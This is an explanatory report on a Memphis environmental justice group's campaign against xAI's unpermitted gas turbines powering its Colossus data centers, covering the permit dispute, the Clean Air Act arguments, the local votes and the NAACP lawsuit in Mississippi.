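# Memphis Community Against Pollution and the gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center

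## The group, the neighborhood and the campaign

Memphis Community Against Pollution (MCAP) is an environmental justice organization in Memphis, Tennessee. It works mainly for neighborhoods in the southwest of the city, where Black families have lived beside heavy industry for generations. Since August 2024, it has campaigned against the gas turbines that xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, installed to power its Colossus 1 data center there. xAI had no air permits for the turbines. The company has since added a second data center, Colossus 2, which draws power from turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

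Two other organizations matter as much to the story as MCAP. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law firm, requested the records, wrote the legal letters and arranged the aerial photographs. SELC threatened to sue xAI in 2025 on behalf of the NAACP, the national civil rights organization, and did so in 2026. MCAP supports the lawsuit but did not bring it. MCAP's own work is canvassing, filling public meetings and marching.

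### Origins in a pipeline fight

In December 2019 the oil companies Plains All American and Valero Energy announced the Byhalia pipeline, which would carry crude oil 45 miles and run through Southwest Memphis. A direct route would have crossed wealthier white neighborhoods, according to Training For Change's *Craft of Campaigns S1E9*, and the companies chose one that went twenty miles out of the way. When somebody at a neighborhood forum in February 2020 asked why, a land agent for Plains answered, "We took, basically, a point of least resistance." Opponents repeated the remark hundreds of times.

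The group formed that October, after a second meeting with the developers. KeShaun Pearson's mother had stood up to denounce the company. Pearson told Menon in *Meet KeShaun Pearson, champion of change* that some of the people at the meeting gathered in the parking lot afterwards and decided to fight. They called themselves Memphis Community Against the Pipeline. KeShaun's brother, Justin J. Pearson, co-founded the group and became its public face.

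In the pipeline fight, MCAP first tried much of what it later did about xAI. Its members canvassed Boxtown, the neighborhood on the route, and found residents who had signed away rights to their land without understanding the papers, as well as a few who had refused. The company sued two elderly owners in early 2021 over a combined 0.36 acres. SELC offered to work with the group on a legal strategy, and the environmental group Protect Our Aquifer joined because of the risk to the city's drinking water. Plains gave money to nine local nonprofits, including the Memphis NAACP, and hired that branch's past president as its spokesperson. The companies cancelled the pipeline in 2021.

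The group renamed itself Memphis Community Against Pollution, keeping the initials MCAP. Its next large campaign concerned ethylene oxide, a cancer-causing gas used to sterilize medical equipment. In 2022 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) identified a potential cancer cluster near a Memphis facility that used the gas. Menon credits MCAP with helping build the case for federal limits, and the facility shut down as the EPA moved to tighten them. Justin J. Pearson won a seat in the state legislature in January 2023. KeShaun Pearson now leads MCAP as its executive director.

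### Boxtown and its air

Boxtown is named for the railroad boxcars whose scrap people freed from slavery used to build their first houses there. Word In Black's *Memphis wants to hit pause on Musk's data center boom* (2026) dates its founding to 1863. In the 1980s, residents needed a federal class action against the city to get running water and electricity. By then dozens of polluting plants operated in the area, including a refinery, a coal power plant and a pesticide manufacturer. Anthropocene Alliance's *How Memphians are holding xAI accountable* (2026) lists a steel mill, an oil refinery and a gas-fired power plant among the present neighbors. KeShaun Pearson calls Boxtown a "sacrifice zone" and says its cancer rate is four times the national average, though he names no study.

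xAI's turbines added exhaust from burning natural gas. A gas turbine is essentially a stationary jet engine. It compresses air, burns gas in it, and uses the hot exhaust to spin a shaft that drives a generator. The flame is so hot that nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine, so even a turbine burning very clean fuel makes nitrogen oxides (NOx). The exhaust also contains carbon monoxide, the carcinogen formaldehyde, and PM2.5, particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs. An operator can install a catalyst that uses ammonia to turn most of the NOx into nitrogen and water before it leaves the stack.

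NOx does harm in two ways. Nitrogen dioxide, one of the NOx gases, irritates the airways of people who live nearby. Sunlight also splits nitrogen dioxide, freeing an oxygen atom that joins an oxygen molecule to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Organic vapors from fuels, solvents and trees keep this cycle going by helping turn the leftover nitric oxide back into nitrogen dioxide. These reactions take hours, so wind may carry the gases from a turbine in Boxtown to another part of the region before ozone forms.

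The Shelby County Health Department issues and enforces air permits in Memphis, including those for gas turbines, so the officials MCAP had to persuade were local. Under the federal Clean Air Act, the EPA sets national standards, and the states do most of the permitting and enforcement under plans the EPA approves. Tennessee lets a few of its large counties run their own programs, though the EPA can still intervene.

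### Colossus 1 arrives

On June 5, 2024, the Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, announced at a press conference that xAI would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in the city. Local officials had negotiated with the company in private for months, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, and the announcement left out how the company would power the facility. Residents of Boxtown learned of it from the news. Menon writes that even city council members were surprised at how fast the approvals came.

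xAI chose the site for speed. In a clip that Democracy Now!'s *Colossus Failure* replayed in April 2026, Musk said xAI could not wait for a new building and had looked for abandoned factories in good condition. The company found one in Southwest Memphis that the appliance maker Electrolux had left empty. The land was already zoned for industry, and Colossus went live in 122 days.

A grid connection takes longer than that. A data center of this size needs a substation to lower the high voltage of transmission lines to a level a building can use, and the old factory didn't have one large enough. xAI has since built two, which allow it to draw up to 300 megawatts for Colossus 1. To run its computers before the first was ready, the company brought in portable gas turbines.

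Nearby residents were the first to see the rows of turbines, and they reported them. On August 1, 2024, SELC sent the Health Department a public records request for any permits at the site. The department replied that it had found none, so opponents could then cite the regulator's own files. Later that month, SELC wrote to the department on behalf of MCAP, the Sierra Club and Young, Gifted & Green, an environmental justice group led by LaTricea Adams, to request an investigation. KeShaun Pearson says that MCAP also went to the EPA in November and heard that the agency was still working out its guidance.

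### Counting the turbines

In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines around the clock. For some months that number was generally accepted, including by people who did not support the company. Menon's sympathetic profile of Pearson, from about March, also says Colossus was running 15.

SELC then worked with SouthWings, a nonprofit whose volunteer pilots fly for conservation groups, to photograph the site from the air. The pictures, which SELC lists under April 9, 2025, showed 35 turbines. SELC put their combined capacity at 421 megawatts, more than the 300 megawatts Colossus 1 can now draw from the grid.

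Days later, Mayor Paul Young said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running, a claim that ordinary photographs could not disprove. So SELC and SouthWings went back with a thermal camera, which shows whether a turbine is running by registering the heat of its exhaust stack. SELC dates these images April 24 and says they showed more than 30 turbines in operation. Anthropocene Alliance gives the exact count as 33, though it wrongly describes the images as satellite pictures.

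The thermal image recorded a single moment, so it could not show how many turbines ran on the day Young spoke, how hard the 33 were working, or how much NOx they emitted. Still, 33 hot stacks out of 35 is very hard to reconcile with a site that normally ran 15. The mayor's number most likely came from the permit application, which listed the turbines xAI wanted to keep but not the others already on site. The same number misled some of the press. xAI had no permit for any of the turbines that spring, but Black News and Views' *Black Tennesseans fight back against Elon Musk-owned supercomputer posing environmental threat* reported that the Health Department had permitted 15 and that xAI had exceeded its allowance.

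### The April hearing and the protests

The timing of the flights mattered because the Health Department had called a public hearing on the application for April 25, the day after the date SELC gives for the thermal images. MCAP had spent the spring preparing people for the hearing. Pearson urged supporters to attend city council, county commission and utility meetings, which he called "places you usually don't see folks". On April 12, Adams spoke at a town hall on xAI in a South Memphis church.

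Hundreds of people came to the hearing, and according to SELC, every commenter opposed the permit. At a forum the department sponsored that spring, xAI's representative, Brent Mayo, gave prepared remarks and walked out when the meeting turned confrontational. The Pearson brothers led a protest outside the department's headquarters, where Justin Pearson addressed its director, Michelle Taylor, and the county mayor, Lee Harris, by name and told them to deny the permit.

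The department granted the permit in July, for 15 turbines. By then the NAACP had given notice that it would sue, and xAI had removed the turbines that the permit did not cover. Nobody can say exactly how much the crowds, the photographs and the lawyers each contributed to the removal, but the legal notice was the last of these pressures before it.

### The case for the project

Supporters of Colossus made economic and legal arguments. Bobby White, the Chamber's chief public policy officer, told a Memphis radio station that the turbines were temporary and that xAI was there to stay. "They came and they made investment in us," he said, pointing out that the company had taken no public incentive and was not in the PILOT (payment in lieu of taxes) program, under which a company pays no property tax for a period of years.

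This matters somewhat in Memphis because of the building's previous owner, Electrolux. Pearson recounted on Democracy Now! that Electrolux had received a discount on the property and a PILOT deal, and then left. A company that pays its property tax in full is a better deal for the city in that respect, but Pearson replies that xAI has also brought far fewer jobs than it promised.

xAI later committed to a plant next door to Colossus 1 that will treat wastewater for cooling. The plant's backers expect it to cut the strain on the city's aquifer by 9 percent. Sarah Houston of Protect Our Aquifer, which had pressed for the plant, thinks it could be a "net positive". xAI also announced an 88-acre solar farm that will probably generate about 30 megawatts, a tenth of what Colossus 1 can draw from the grid.

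The Chamber, the mayor and the Health Department all said temporary turbines needed no permit if they stayed in one place for less than a year. If they were right, xAI had broken no rule by installing 35 of them, and the campaign's main accusation was wrong.

Tax money became the one thing the two sides could agree on. On August 19, 2025, after months of pressure from community groups, the city council passed an ordinance that reserves 25 percent of the city's tax revenue from xAI for the areas closest to its facilities, in practice those within five miles. The first sum was nearly $3.3 million. If that is the reserved quarter, the city's total revenue from the company was about $13 million. In August 2026, the Memphis Flyer reported on the spending plan then before the council, which included $1.4 million for home repairs, $500,000 for neighborhood cleanup, $300,000 for blight, and smaller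 items. Less than 4 percent of the money would go toward air pollution, the problem that had started the campaign: $100,000 for environmental monitoring, including air quality, and $20,000 for air conditioners, fans, filters and purifiers for people nearby.

### The moratorium vote

By the spring of 2026, MCAP was asking for more than permits. In April, KeShaun Pearson called for a moratorium on new data centers, citing the one Maine lawmakers had just passed. The council was unlikely to pass one. At a committee meeting the year before, only Yolanda Cooper-Sutton had voted against selling xAI land for the wastewater plant.

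xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, changed the mood in August when it revealed a fourth data center on land it already owned. *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk’s xAI calls ‘home’* (Wittenberg, 2026) reported that Councilmember JB Smiley Jr. found out from social media. He sponsored a draft ordinance to pause approvals of new data centers for one year while the city considered new zoning requirements. It would not have affected existing data centers. An ordinance in Memphis must pass three council votes, and all thirteen members voted yes on the first on August 18.

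That unanimity did not last. The Chamber urged a "no" vote, and by the second reading on September 1 some at City Hall had begun to push back, according to The Daily Memphian's *Fight about data center pause builds at City Hall* (2026). MCAP responded with a week of events before the third vote, scheduled for October 6. It released an air quality report on September 30 and held a community meeting the next evening, with Smiley and Justin Pearson, who was running for Congress, as guests. It held an open forum with allied groups on October 2, and for the day of the vote it asked supporters to gather at a downtown park and march on City Hall.

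The council postponed the vote on a data center pause again, and the chamber erupted in anger. The Daily Memphian reported in *Anger erupts at City Hall as data center pause vote pushed* that police and security cleared the room and the council canceled the rest of an agenda of more than 30 items. In *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*, Gainor and Reiss (2026) also reported a fist fight.

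On October 20 the moratorium failed on a 6–6 tie. The council then passed a 135-day pause by 7 votes to 5, according to West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*. Six members who had backed the ordinance in August must have turned against it, unless the council's membership had changed. Its length may have been one reason, since Gainor and Reiss give the defeated version as 18 months, while CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* gives the original as one year.

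Cardozo (2026) reported in *Paul Young defiende pausa de 135 días para nuevas solicitudes* that Mayor Young defended the shorter pause, which applies to new applications. Counted from the vote, the pause runs until early March 2027. The council plans to use the time to review zoning. Councilwoman Rhonda Logan argued that land use was the only power the council had, and said Musk could open Colossus where he did because the site was already zoned industrial.

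## Did the temporary turbines need a permit?

### The 364-day claim

On August 10, 2024, nine days after the Health Department told SELC it had no permits on file, The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* cited a source close to xAI who said the company could run the turbines "by right for 364 days". The source did not say who had decided this, and the Health Department had no written record of a decision. Officials were still citing an exemption in June 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported SELC lawyer Patrick Anderson's response that no such exemption existed for turbines and that the 364 days had run out anyway.

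The claim seems to come from the Clean Air Act's treatment of nonroad engines. The Act requires permits for stationary sources, a term that excludes nonroad engines such as construction equipment, small backup generators and lawn mowers. These machines move around, so requiring a separate permit for each place would make little sense. EPA instead sets emission standards that manufacturers must meet before they sell the engines. A portable engine counts as nonroad only if it stays at a site for less than a year and meets certain other conditions. The 364 days presumably came from that time limit.

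### The August 2024 letter

KeShaun Pearson signed *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024) for MCAP on August 26, alongside LaTricea Adams of Young, Gifted & Green, two Sierra Club officials and three SELC lawyers. They addressed it to Michelle Taylor at the Health Department. They then knew of 18 operating turbines, four large and 14 small.

Their argument starts from the definition of a nonroad engine. The Act excludes engines that are subject to a New Source Performance Standard, a national emission limit that EPA sets for a category of new industrial equipment. Because the Act joins its conditions with an "or", a literal reader could conclude that any engine outside a motor vehicle qualifies, whatever standards apply to it. EPA's regulation rules out that reading. It lists several criteria that each disqualify an engine, including coverage by a performance standard.

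The standard for gas turbines at the time, Subpart KKKK, covers stationary turbines that can take in more than 10 million British thermal units of fuel energy per hour (10 MMBtu/hr). A turbine on a trailer can count as stationary. Under the definition, a turbine is stationary if it does not propel itself while working, and it "may, however, be mounted on a vehicle for portability."

If the turbines were stationary sources, the county's air rules applied. Those rules require a permit before construction of a new source of air pollution begins, and they count installation as construction. The rules list exemptions, but the signers found none that fit xAI's turbines. On this reading, xAI needed its permits before the turbines arrived and had no one-year grace period.

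The four large turbines show how far above the threshold xAI's machines were. Their make was visible from the property line: they were Solar SMT-130s, rated at 16 megawatts each. The manufacturer's datasheet lists 9,630 Btu of fuel for each kilowatt-hour of electricity, so at full output one turbine takes in:

16,000 kW × 9,630 Btu/kWh = 154,080,000 Btu/hr, or about 154 MMBtu/hr

That is about 15 times the threshold, so no plausible error in the datasheet could bring the figure below it. In a 2015 permit application, a pipeline company in West Virginia also treated the non-mobile version of the same turbine as covered by Subpart KKKK.

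The signers suspected that the 14 smaller turbines needed permits too, but could not be sure because nobody had confirmed their make. A press report put them at 2.5 megawatts each, apparently based on satellite images from a user of X. Scaling down from the SMT-130 gave a heat input of about 24 MMBtu/hr, and similar small turbines from other manufacturers had figures in the same range. At the SMT-130's ratio of heat input to power output, any turbine above roughly one megawatt crosses the threshold, so these would cross it even if they were considerably smaller than reported.

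The suspicion was right. *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an annotated guide to the permits and lawsuits, reproduces a later count in which SELC identified the 14 as Caterpillar units of 5.2 megawatts, each with a heat input of 60 MMBtu/hr. The signers had put the 18 turbines at about 100 megawatts, but with the Caterpillar figure the total is about 137. Their estimate of 130 tons of NOx a year, which would have made the turbines the county's ninth-largest source, was probably too low as well.

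### The Health Department's position

The department first put its legal reasoning in writing in July 2025, almost a year after the letter. *xAI Colossus Memphis* quotes the department as saying that "no exemption is needed", because permit rules for stationary sources do not apply to nonroad engines or to temporary activities that fall short of beginning construction. The department counted temporary turbines of any size as nonroad engines.

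SELC replied that the department had quoted the federal definition of a nonroad engine without the part about performance standards. The omission is serious because the argument in the August 2024 letter depended on that part. The point about temporary activities is also hard to reconcile with a county rule that treats installation as construction.

The department's best defense is that it had consulted EPA. The Tri-State Defender reported that the department's lawyer, David Ayliffe, later said EPA had told the department in several discussions that temporary turbines needed no permit. If so, the department had some reason to act as it did, although informal advice cannot change a regulation.

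Even under the department's theory, some turbines may have stayed longer than allowed. Using satellite images, SELC counted 14 Caterpillar units on site on June 12, 2024, and four on July 1, 2025. Unless those four were replacements, they had been there for more than a year.

### The permit for 15 turbines

xAI made its January 2025 application through a subsidiary, CTC Property, as Hardiman (2025) reported in *XAI plans to use natural gas turbines long-term*. The Health Department received more than 1,000 public comments, according to Hardiman's *Despite community concern, xAI gets air-emissions permit* (2025). One came from the Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America, whose *Comment re* (2025) urged the department to deny the permit until it had investigated the turbines' effect on the air. Taylor had already warned people not to expect too much of the process. A permit, she told The Daily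 Memphian, "does not mean a project is healthy or of benefit to the public interest".

On July 2 the department issued the permit, which covers 15 Solar SMT-130 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts and limits their emissions over any 12-month period. The table compares the limits reported in *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center* with the thresholds at which a site counts as a major source under the Clean Air Act's operating-permit and toxic-pollutant programs.

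| Pollutant | Permit limit (tons a year) | Major-source threshold (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|
| NOx | 87 | 100 |
| Carbon monoxide | 94 | 100 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 85 | 100 |
| Particulate matter | 73 | 100 |
| Formaldehyde | 9.8 | 10 |
| All hazardous air pollutants together | nearly 14 | 25 |

Regulators compare these thresholds with a site's potential to emit, which is the most it could release in a year at full capacity within any enforceable limits. Its actual emissions may be much lower. A new plant of this kind must go through the strictest federal review before construction if its potential to emit reaches a separate threshold of 250 tons. That review requires the best available pollution controls and a study of the effect on surrounding air.

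An operator whose equipment could exceed an emissions threshold may accept enforceable permit limits that keep it below. The equipment is then called a "synthetic minor" source, because it would be a major source without those limits. This is proper, and EPA describes it as an ordinary option. However, with formaldehyde at 9.8 tons and the threshold at 10, there is very little room for error.

How much depends on the conditions is easy to work out for NOx. EPA's limit for turbines of this size had been 25 parts per million (ppm) in the exhaust, equivalent to 0.092 pounds of NOx per MMBtu of gas. Fifteen SMT-130s running at that rate for all 8,760 hours of a year would emit:

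15 × 154 × 0.092 × 8,760 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 930 tons

That is nearly four times the 250-ton threshold, so the site depends on pollution controls to remain a minor source. With them, xAI's turbines are supposed to reach 2 ppm, which brings the total down to about 75 tons. The 87-ton limit therefore allows year-round operation at full power, with a small margin for start-ups and other periods of higher emissions.

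That equipment is the ammonia catalyst, known as selective catalytic reduction. It works well only within a certain temperature range, so it removes less NOx while a turbine is warming up or running at low power. The Greater Memphis Chamber compared the catalyst to a car's catalytic converter.

The Chamber said 2 ppm was 92 percent below the federal limit, and xAI said the controls would make the site "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country". These claims have some merit, because EPA does not require catalytic reduction on turbines of this size, even under the standards it adopted in 2026. The Chamber also described the 15 turbines as a secondary backup, to be used after a bank of batteries. If xAI uses them that way, emissions should be far below the yearly limits, but the permit allows the company to run them around the clock.

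*xAI Colossus Memphis* reports critics' objections that the permit sets no hourly limits on NOx and doesn't require continuous monitors in the stacks. The Health Department's draft permit for similar turbines at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Allen plant had both monitors and three-hour limits. Short-term limits matter for smog because a plant can stay within a 12-month total while emitting heavily on the hot days when ozone builds up.

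MCAP's main objection was that the department had not addressed the past year's turbine use. In SELC's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), KeShaun Pearson said the department had approved the permit "without meaningfully addressing the unlawful use of turbines on the site". In the same release, the NAACP's Abre' Conner was glad that 15 turbines now faced more scrutiny but thought the department could have done more. SELC also cited a July 1 satellite image that showed at least 24 turbines, so xAI had not finished removing the extra ones when the department granted the permit.

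The department answered that the temporary turbines were not pertinent to an application for permanent ones, the Memphis Flyer reported. It also said it had no legal basis for denying an otherwise lawful permit because of a neighborhood's cumulative pollution. Cumulative pollution is central to MCAP's complaint about Southwest Memphis, where each new plant gets its own permit.

### The appeal

On July 16, SELC appealed on behalf of the NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green to the Memphis and Shelby County Air Pollution Control Board, whose members are appointed by the city and county mayors. The two groups wanted the board to declare that large turbines could not be nonroad engines, and to cancel the permit (NAACP, 2025). MCAP was not a party to the appeal.

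The challenge to the permit depended on whether the older turbines were nonroad engines. The department had treated the site as a new minor source with no existing equipment. SELC said it was already a major source, because at least 11 turbines not covered by the permit were running there when it was issued and could emit at least 560 tons of NOx a year. Adding equipment to a major source triggers the strict federal review at 40 tons of NOx a year, a much lower threshold than for a new source, and the 15 new turbines were allowed 87 tons. But if the older turbines were nonroad engines, they were not part of any stationary source and their emissions did not count.

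In a reply carried by WREG, xAI called the appeal "baseless" and "politically driven". The company said it had decommissioned all the temporary turbines and was operating only those the permit allowed. Its reliance on the permit is slightly odd, since Stephenson and Wadhwani (2025) reported in *NAACP, others appeal xAI turbine permits for Memphis data center* that under the county air code an appeal suspends the permit until the board decides.

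The board heard the case on December 15, 2025, at the University of Memphis. xAI and the Health Department had asked it to dismiss the appeal. Six people from each side could speak first. According to the Memphis Flyer, nobody had handed in a comment card in favor of xAI, so the chairman called on people whose names the company had provided. After seven hours, the board voted 6–1 to dismiss the appeal, with L. Yu Lin opposed.

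Accounts of the board's reasons differ. SELC says the board found the appeal moot, meaning that the thing in dispute was already gone. The Tri-State Defender agrees that the removal of the temporary turbines helped xAI, but adds that most members accepted the argument by xAI's lawyer that the law on such turbines was "clear as mud". The Memphis Flyer attributes the outcome to EPA's reported advice. Amanda Garcia of SELC complained that the board had never considered the merits, which would be true if it dismissed the appeal as moot.

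Mootness is a reasonable answer to the challenge to the permit because, with the extra turbines gone, the department could have canceled the permit, processed a new application and reached much the same result. It is a poor answer on the department's policy, which remained in force and would still let xAI or another company bring in temporary turbines without telling anyone. Some board members seem to have seen this problem, since The Daily Memphian's *While board finds xAI's air emissions permit valid, they were skeptical* (2025) reported doubts about the turbines and a possible change of policy.

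### EPA's January 2026 rule

Less than a month later, EPA finished revising its turbine standards. SELC says the agency stated that even portable or temporary turbines require permits, and that this refuted claims by the Health Department, the Chamber and the mayor. SELC is a party to the dispute, so its account needs checking against the text of the rule.

In *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), EPA wrote that it had historically regulated turbines, "even those that may be portable", as stationary sources. Because the performance standards apply to all turbines that meet their criteria, including portable ones, the current definition of a nonroad engine excludes those turbines. The August 2024 letter made nearly the same argument.

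EPA had considered exempting temporary turbines, as several commenters wanted. It declined because it has never written nonroad standards for turbines, so an exempt turbine might have been "subject to no emission standards at all". The Health Department's theory has the same practical problem. A lawn mower needs no local permit because its manufacturer has had to meet a federal standard. Under the department's theory, a 16-megawatt turbine would also need no local permit, even though its manufacturer has had no such standard to meet.

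SELC's summary goes further than the text. A performance standard limits emissions, while the duty to get a construction permit comes from state and local programs. EPA gives those programs considerable freedom in handling smaller sources, and it suggested that they use a general permit to speed up permitting for temporary turbines. In Shelby County the difference is small, because the county requires a permit for any new source not on its list of exemptions.

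EPA also disclaimed any retroactive effect, so the new standards don't determine whether xAI broke the law in 2024. But the passage on nonroad engines describes a definition that was already in force when the turbines arrived, and it deserves more weight than the conversations with EPA that the Health Department's lawyer recounted at a hearing. xAI very probably needed permits before it installed the turbines, though the board never ruled on the question. The NAACP has since raised a similar question in federal court in Mississippi.

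For the future, the rule is in some ways favorable to companies like xAI. EPA created a class of temporary turbines that may stay in one place for up to 24 months, twice the grace period xAI's side claimed. These turbines must meet a limit of 25 ppm, which they can do without a catalyst and which is more than 12 times the level the Memphis turbines are supposed to reach. The owner needs little more than a manufacturer's certificate and a test every five years. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines* criticized the rule as a whole for requiring catalytic reduction only on large new turbines that run much of the time.

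If a turbine stays longer than 24 months, EPA will treat it as never having been temporary, and the owner may be liable for the whole period. Replacing one temporary turbine with another or moving it around the site does not restart the 24-month period. Commenters had worried about companies gathering many temporary turbines in one place, as xAI did, and EPA left it to permitting authorities to set further limits in such cases. EPA also left open the possibility of writing nonroad standards for portable turbines later. Turbines certified to those standards could then avoid needing stationary-source permits.

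In April 2026, according to the Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice* (2026), CTC Property asked to convert the Memphis permit into an operating permit, reduce the number of turbines from 15 to 12 and add the requirements of EPA's new standard. The department said it intended to agree. All 12 are SMT-130s, the model that Pearson and his co-signers had identified at the site in August 2024. Coverage by a federal turbine standard depends on heat input and date of construction, not on how long the owner means to keep the turbine. Applying such a standard to these 12 turbines seems hard to reconcile with the department's earlier treatment of the first four as nonroad engines.

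## The threatened lawsuit in Memphis and the case filed in Mississippi

### How a citizen suit works

The Health Department believed temporary turbines needed no permit, so it would not penalize xAI for lacking one. In such cases, the Clean Air Act lets private parties enforce the law themselves by filing a citizen suit in federal court. They can sue over violations of emission limits, permit requirements and state plans approved by EPA. A judge can order the company to stop the violations and can impose civil penalties. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) lists the maximum penalty as $124,426 a day for each violation. The penalties go to the federal government, and the plaintiffs can recover only their legal costs.

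Plaintiffs in most citizen suits must give the company, the state and EPA 60 days' notice before suing. This gives the company time to comply and the regulators time to bring their own case. If EPA or the state is already diligently pursuing the violation in court, the private suit cannot go ahead. The one exception to the waiting period is a suit over the construction of a major source without the required federal permit, which anyone may file immediately. Lawyers in such cases tend to send the notice anyway, because they usually have other claims that need it.

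### The June 2025 notice

SELC sent xAI a notice of intent to sue on June 17, 2025, on behalf of the NAACP. MCAP was not the named claimant, although KeShaun Pearson had signed the August 2024 letter that made many of the same legal arguments. Fortune reported that "the NAACP and an environmental group" intended to sue, but the environmental group was presumably SELC, which was representing the NAACP.

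The notice accused xAI of building a major source of pollution without a Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) permit, which a company receives after the strict federal review described above. It also accused xAI of operating without the best available control technology. A regulator chooses this technology plant by plant to achieve the largest reduction in pollution possible at a reasonable cost. xAI had never applied for a PSD permit, so no regulator had made that choice. Installing catalysts voluntarily would not have corrected the violation, because no permit would have required xAI to keep them running.

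SELC's other two accusations concerned the federal rules on hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde and the county's construction permit rules, which are federally enforceable because they are part of an EPA-approved plan. All four accusations depended on the turbines being stationary sources rather than nonroad engines.

In an appendix to the notice, SELC estimated the site's potential to emit. The estimate for the 16 turbines there in June 2024 was 440 tons of NOx a year, above the PSD threshold of 250 tons. For all 35 turbines, it was more than 2,000 tons, which SELC compared with 1,077 tons for the Memphis airport in the 2020 emissions inventory.

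The 440-ton figure mattered most to the legal case because, by that estimate, Colossus 1 was a major source from its first month. It is more than three times SELC's August 2024 estimate of 130 tons, which covered two more turbines.

In the airport comparison, SELC's figure for xAI assumes full power all year and gives no credit for pollution controls that the law does not require, while the airport's figure is an estimate of what aircraft and vehicles there actually released. The comparison therefore does not show that xAI's turbines polluted twice as much as the airport. The thermal images suggest heavy use in April 2025, but nobody has published a full year's operating record. The law relies on potential emissions because a regulator has to decide on a permit before a plant is built, when there are no actual emissions to measure.

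### Why the turbines left Memphis

xAI responded on the day of the notice, according to NNPA, the trade association of Black-owned newspapers. The company's position was that its temporary generators complied with the law. The Health Department granted the permit for 15 turbines two weeks later, and when SELC appealed, xAI said it had decommissioned all the others.

The NAACP's lawyers have since implied that the notice led xAI to remove the turbines. *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI’s Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi*, a press release from Earthjustice, the nonprofit law firm that joined SELC in the later case, says the removal came "after" the notice. It did, but xAI also needed the turbines less by then. In a second notice, which Earthjustice published in 2026, the lawyers wrote that permitted turbines and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies the region's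 grid, were both serving Colossus 1 by the end of the summer of 2025.

Satellite images showed at least 24 turbines on July 1, within two weeks of the notice, down from 35 in the spring. xAI may have begun removing turbines before the notice arrived, so the timing doesn't establish whether the notice prompted the removal.

xAI's next move is better evidence of why it removed the turbines. On July 25, 38 days after the notice, it told Mississippi regulators that it planned to install turbines without permits about ten miles away. If fear of a lawsuit had been the main reason for the removal, xAI would probably not have repeated the practice so soon. Grid power and the new permit are enough to explain the removal, though the notice may well have sped it up.

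The NAACP could have sued on all its claims starting August 16, 2025. It seems never to have sued over Colossus 1. Its 2026 complaint describes the Memphis dispute at length as background but mentions no earlier suit. The Clean Air Act allows suits over past violations if there is evidence that they were repeated, but the extra turbines were gone, so a judge would have had nothing to order xAI to stop.

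### The Southaven plant

At a meeting that NAACP members attended, xAI's Brent Mayo said the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus 1. In July 2025 xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech bought land in Southaven, about a mile from Colossus 2. Mayo then wrote to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that the company believed it could run turbines there without permits.

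The state agency agreed four days later. Its letter required that each turbine stay on a portable unit such as a flatbed trailer, which made it "mobile", and that none remain on site for more than a year. The letter put xAI in a better position in Mississippi than in Memphis, where the Health Department had no written decision. A judge setting a penalty has to consider a company's good-faith efforts to comply, and xAI could cite the letter as evidence of them.

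The first three turbines were on site by August 1. There were 18 by autumn and 27 by early January 2026, with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts. Fourteen of the 27 were the SMT-130 model used in Memphis, and xAI fitted those with ammonia catalysts. The other 13 were mostly larger machines that relied on water injection, which reduces NOx by cooling the flame. The NAACP argues that proper controls could cut the NOx from those 13 by about 90 percent or more.

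While these turbines were running, MZX Tech applied for a permit for a different set on the same land. In March 2026, Mississippi issued the permit for 41 turbines with a capacity of 1,200 megawatts. The complaint quotes emails between EPA and state employees about a "rush to get this permit finalized". The permit did not cover any of the 27 turbines already there, because it was for entirely different makes and models.

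Dividing each site's potential NOx emissions by its generating capacity gives a rough idea of what a permit changes. The figures for unpermitted turbines are estimates by SELC and the NAACP, and the figures for permitted turbines are the legal limits.

| Turbines | Capacity (megawatts) | Potential NOx (tons a year) | Tons per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, 35 unpermitted | 421 | over 2,000 | over 4.7 |
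| Colossus 1, 15 permitted | 247 | 87 | 0.35 |
| Southaven, 27 unpermitted | 495 | about 1,700 | 3.4 |
| Southaven, 41 permitted | 1,200 | 423 | 0.35 |

At both sites, the permitted turbines have about a tenth or less of the unpermitted turbines' potential NOx emissions per megawatt. The unpermitted turbines' actual emissions were probably well below their potential, at least at first. A thermal image from October 31, 2025 showed at least nine of the 18 then on site running, and xAI's consultant told the state that their catalysts and water injection were working. But xAI had no enforceable duty to keep using these controls.

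### The suit and the request for an injunction

SELC and Earthjustice sent the second notice on February 13, 2026, a month after EPA's rule on portable turbines. On April 14, 60 days later, they sued xAI and MZX Tech in the federal court for northern Mississippi on behalf of the NAACP and its Mississippi State Conference. MCAP appears in the complaint only as one of several groups that held public meetings and called for the Memphis turbines to stop.

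An association can sue for its members if at least one of them has suffered harm, so the complaint describes several who live near the plant. One is a nurse who rents a home less than a mile away and wears earplugs at night because of the noise. A couple about five and a half miles away now use their garden less and have discussed moving, although the house has been in their family for more than 20 years. One of the two has been in the hospital with respiratory problems. These accounts don't prove that the turbines made anyone ill, but a reasonable fear of pollution that changes how people use their homes can be enough to sue.

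The NAACP wants the court to declare that xAI broke the law, stop the unpermitted turbines, require the best available pollution controls and impose penalties. At the maximum rate, one violation lasting from August 1, 2025 to the day of filing would cost about $32 million. An order to stop the turbines would be a larger threat to xAI than the penalties, because the turbines power Colossus 2.

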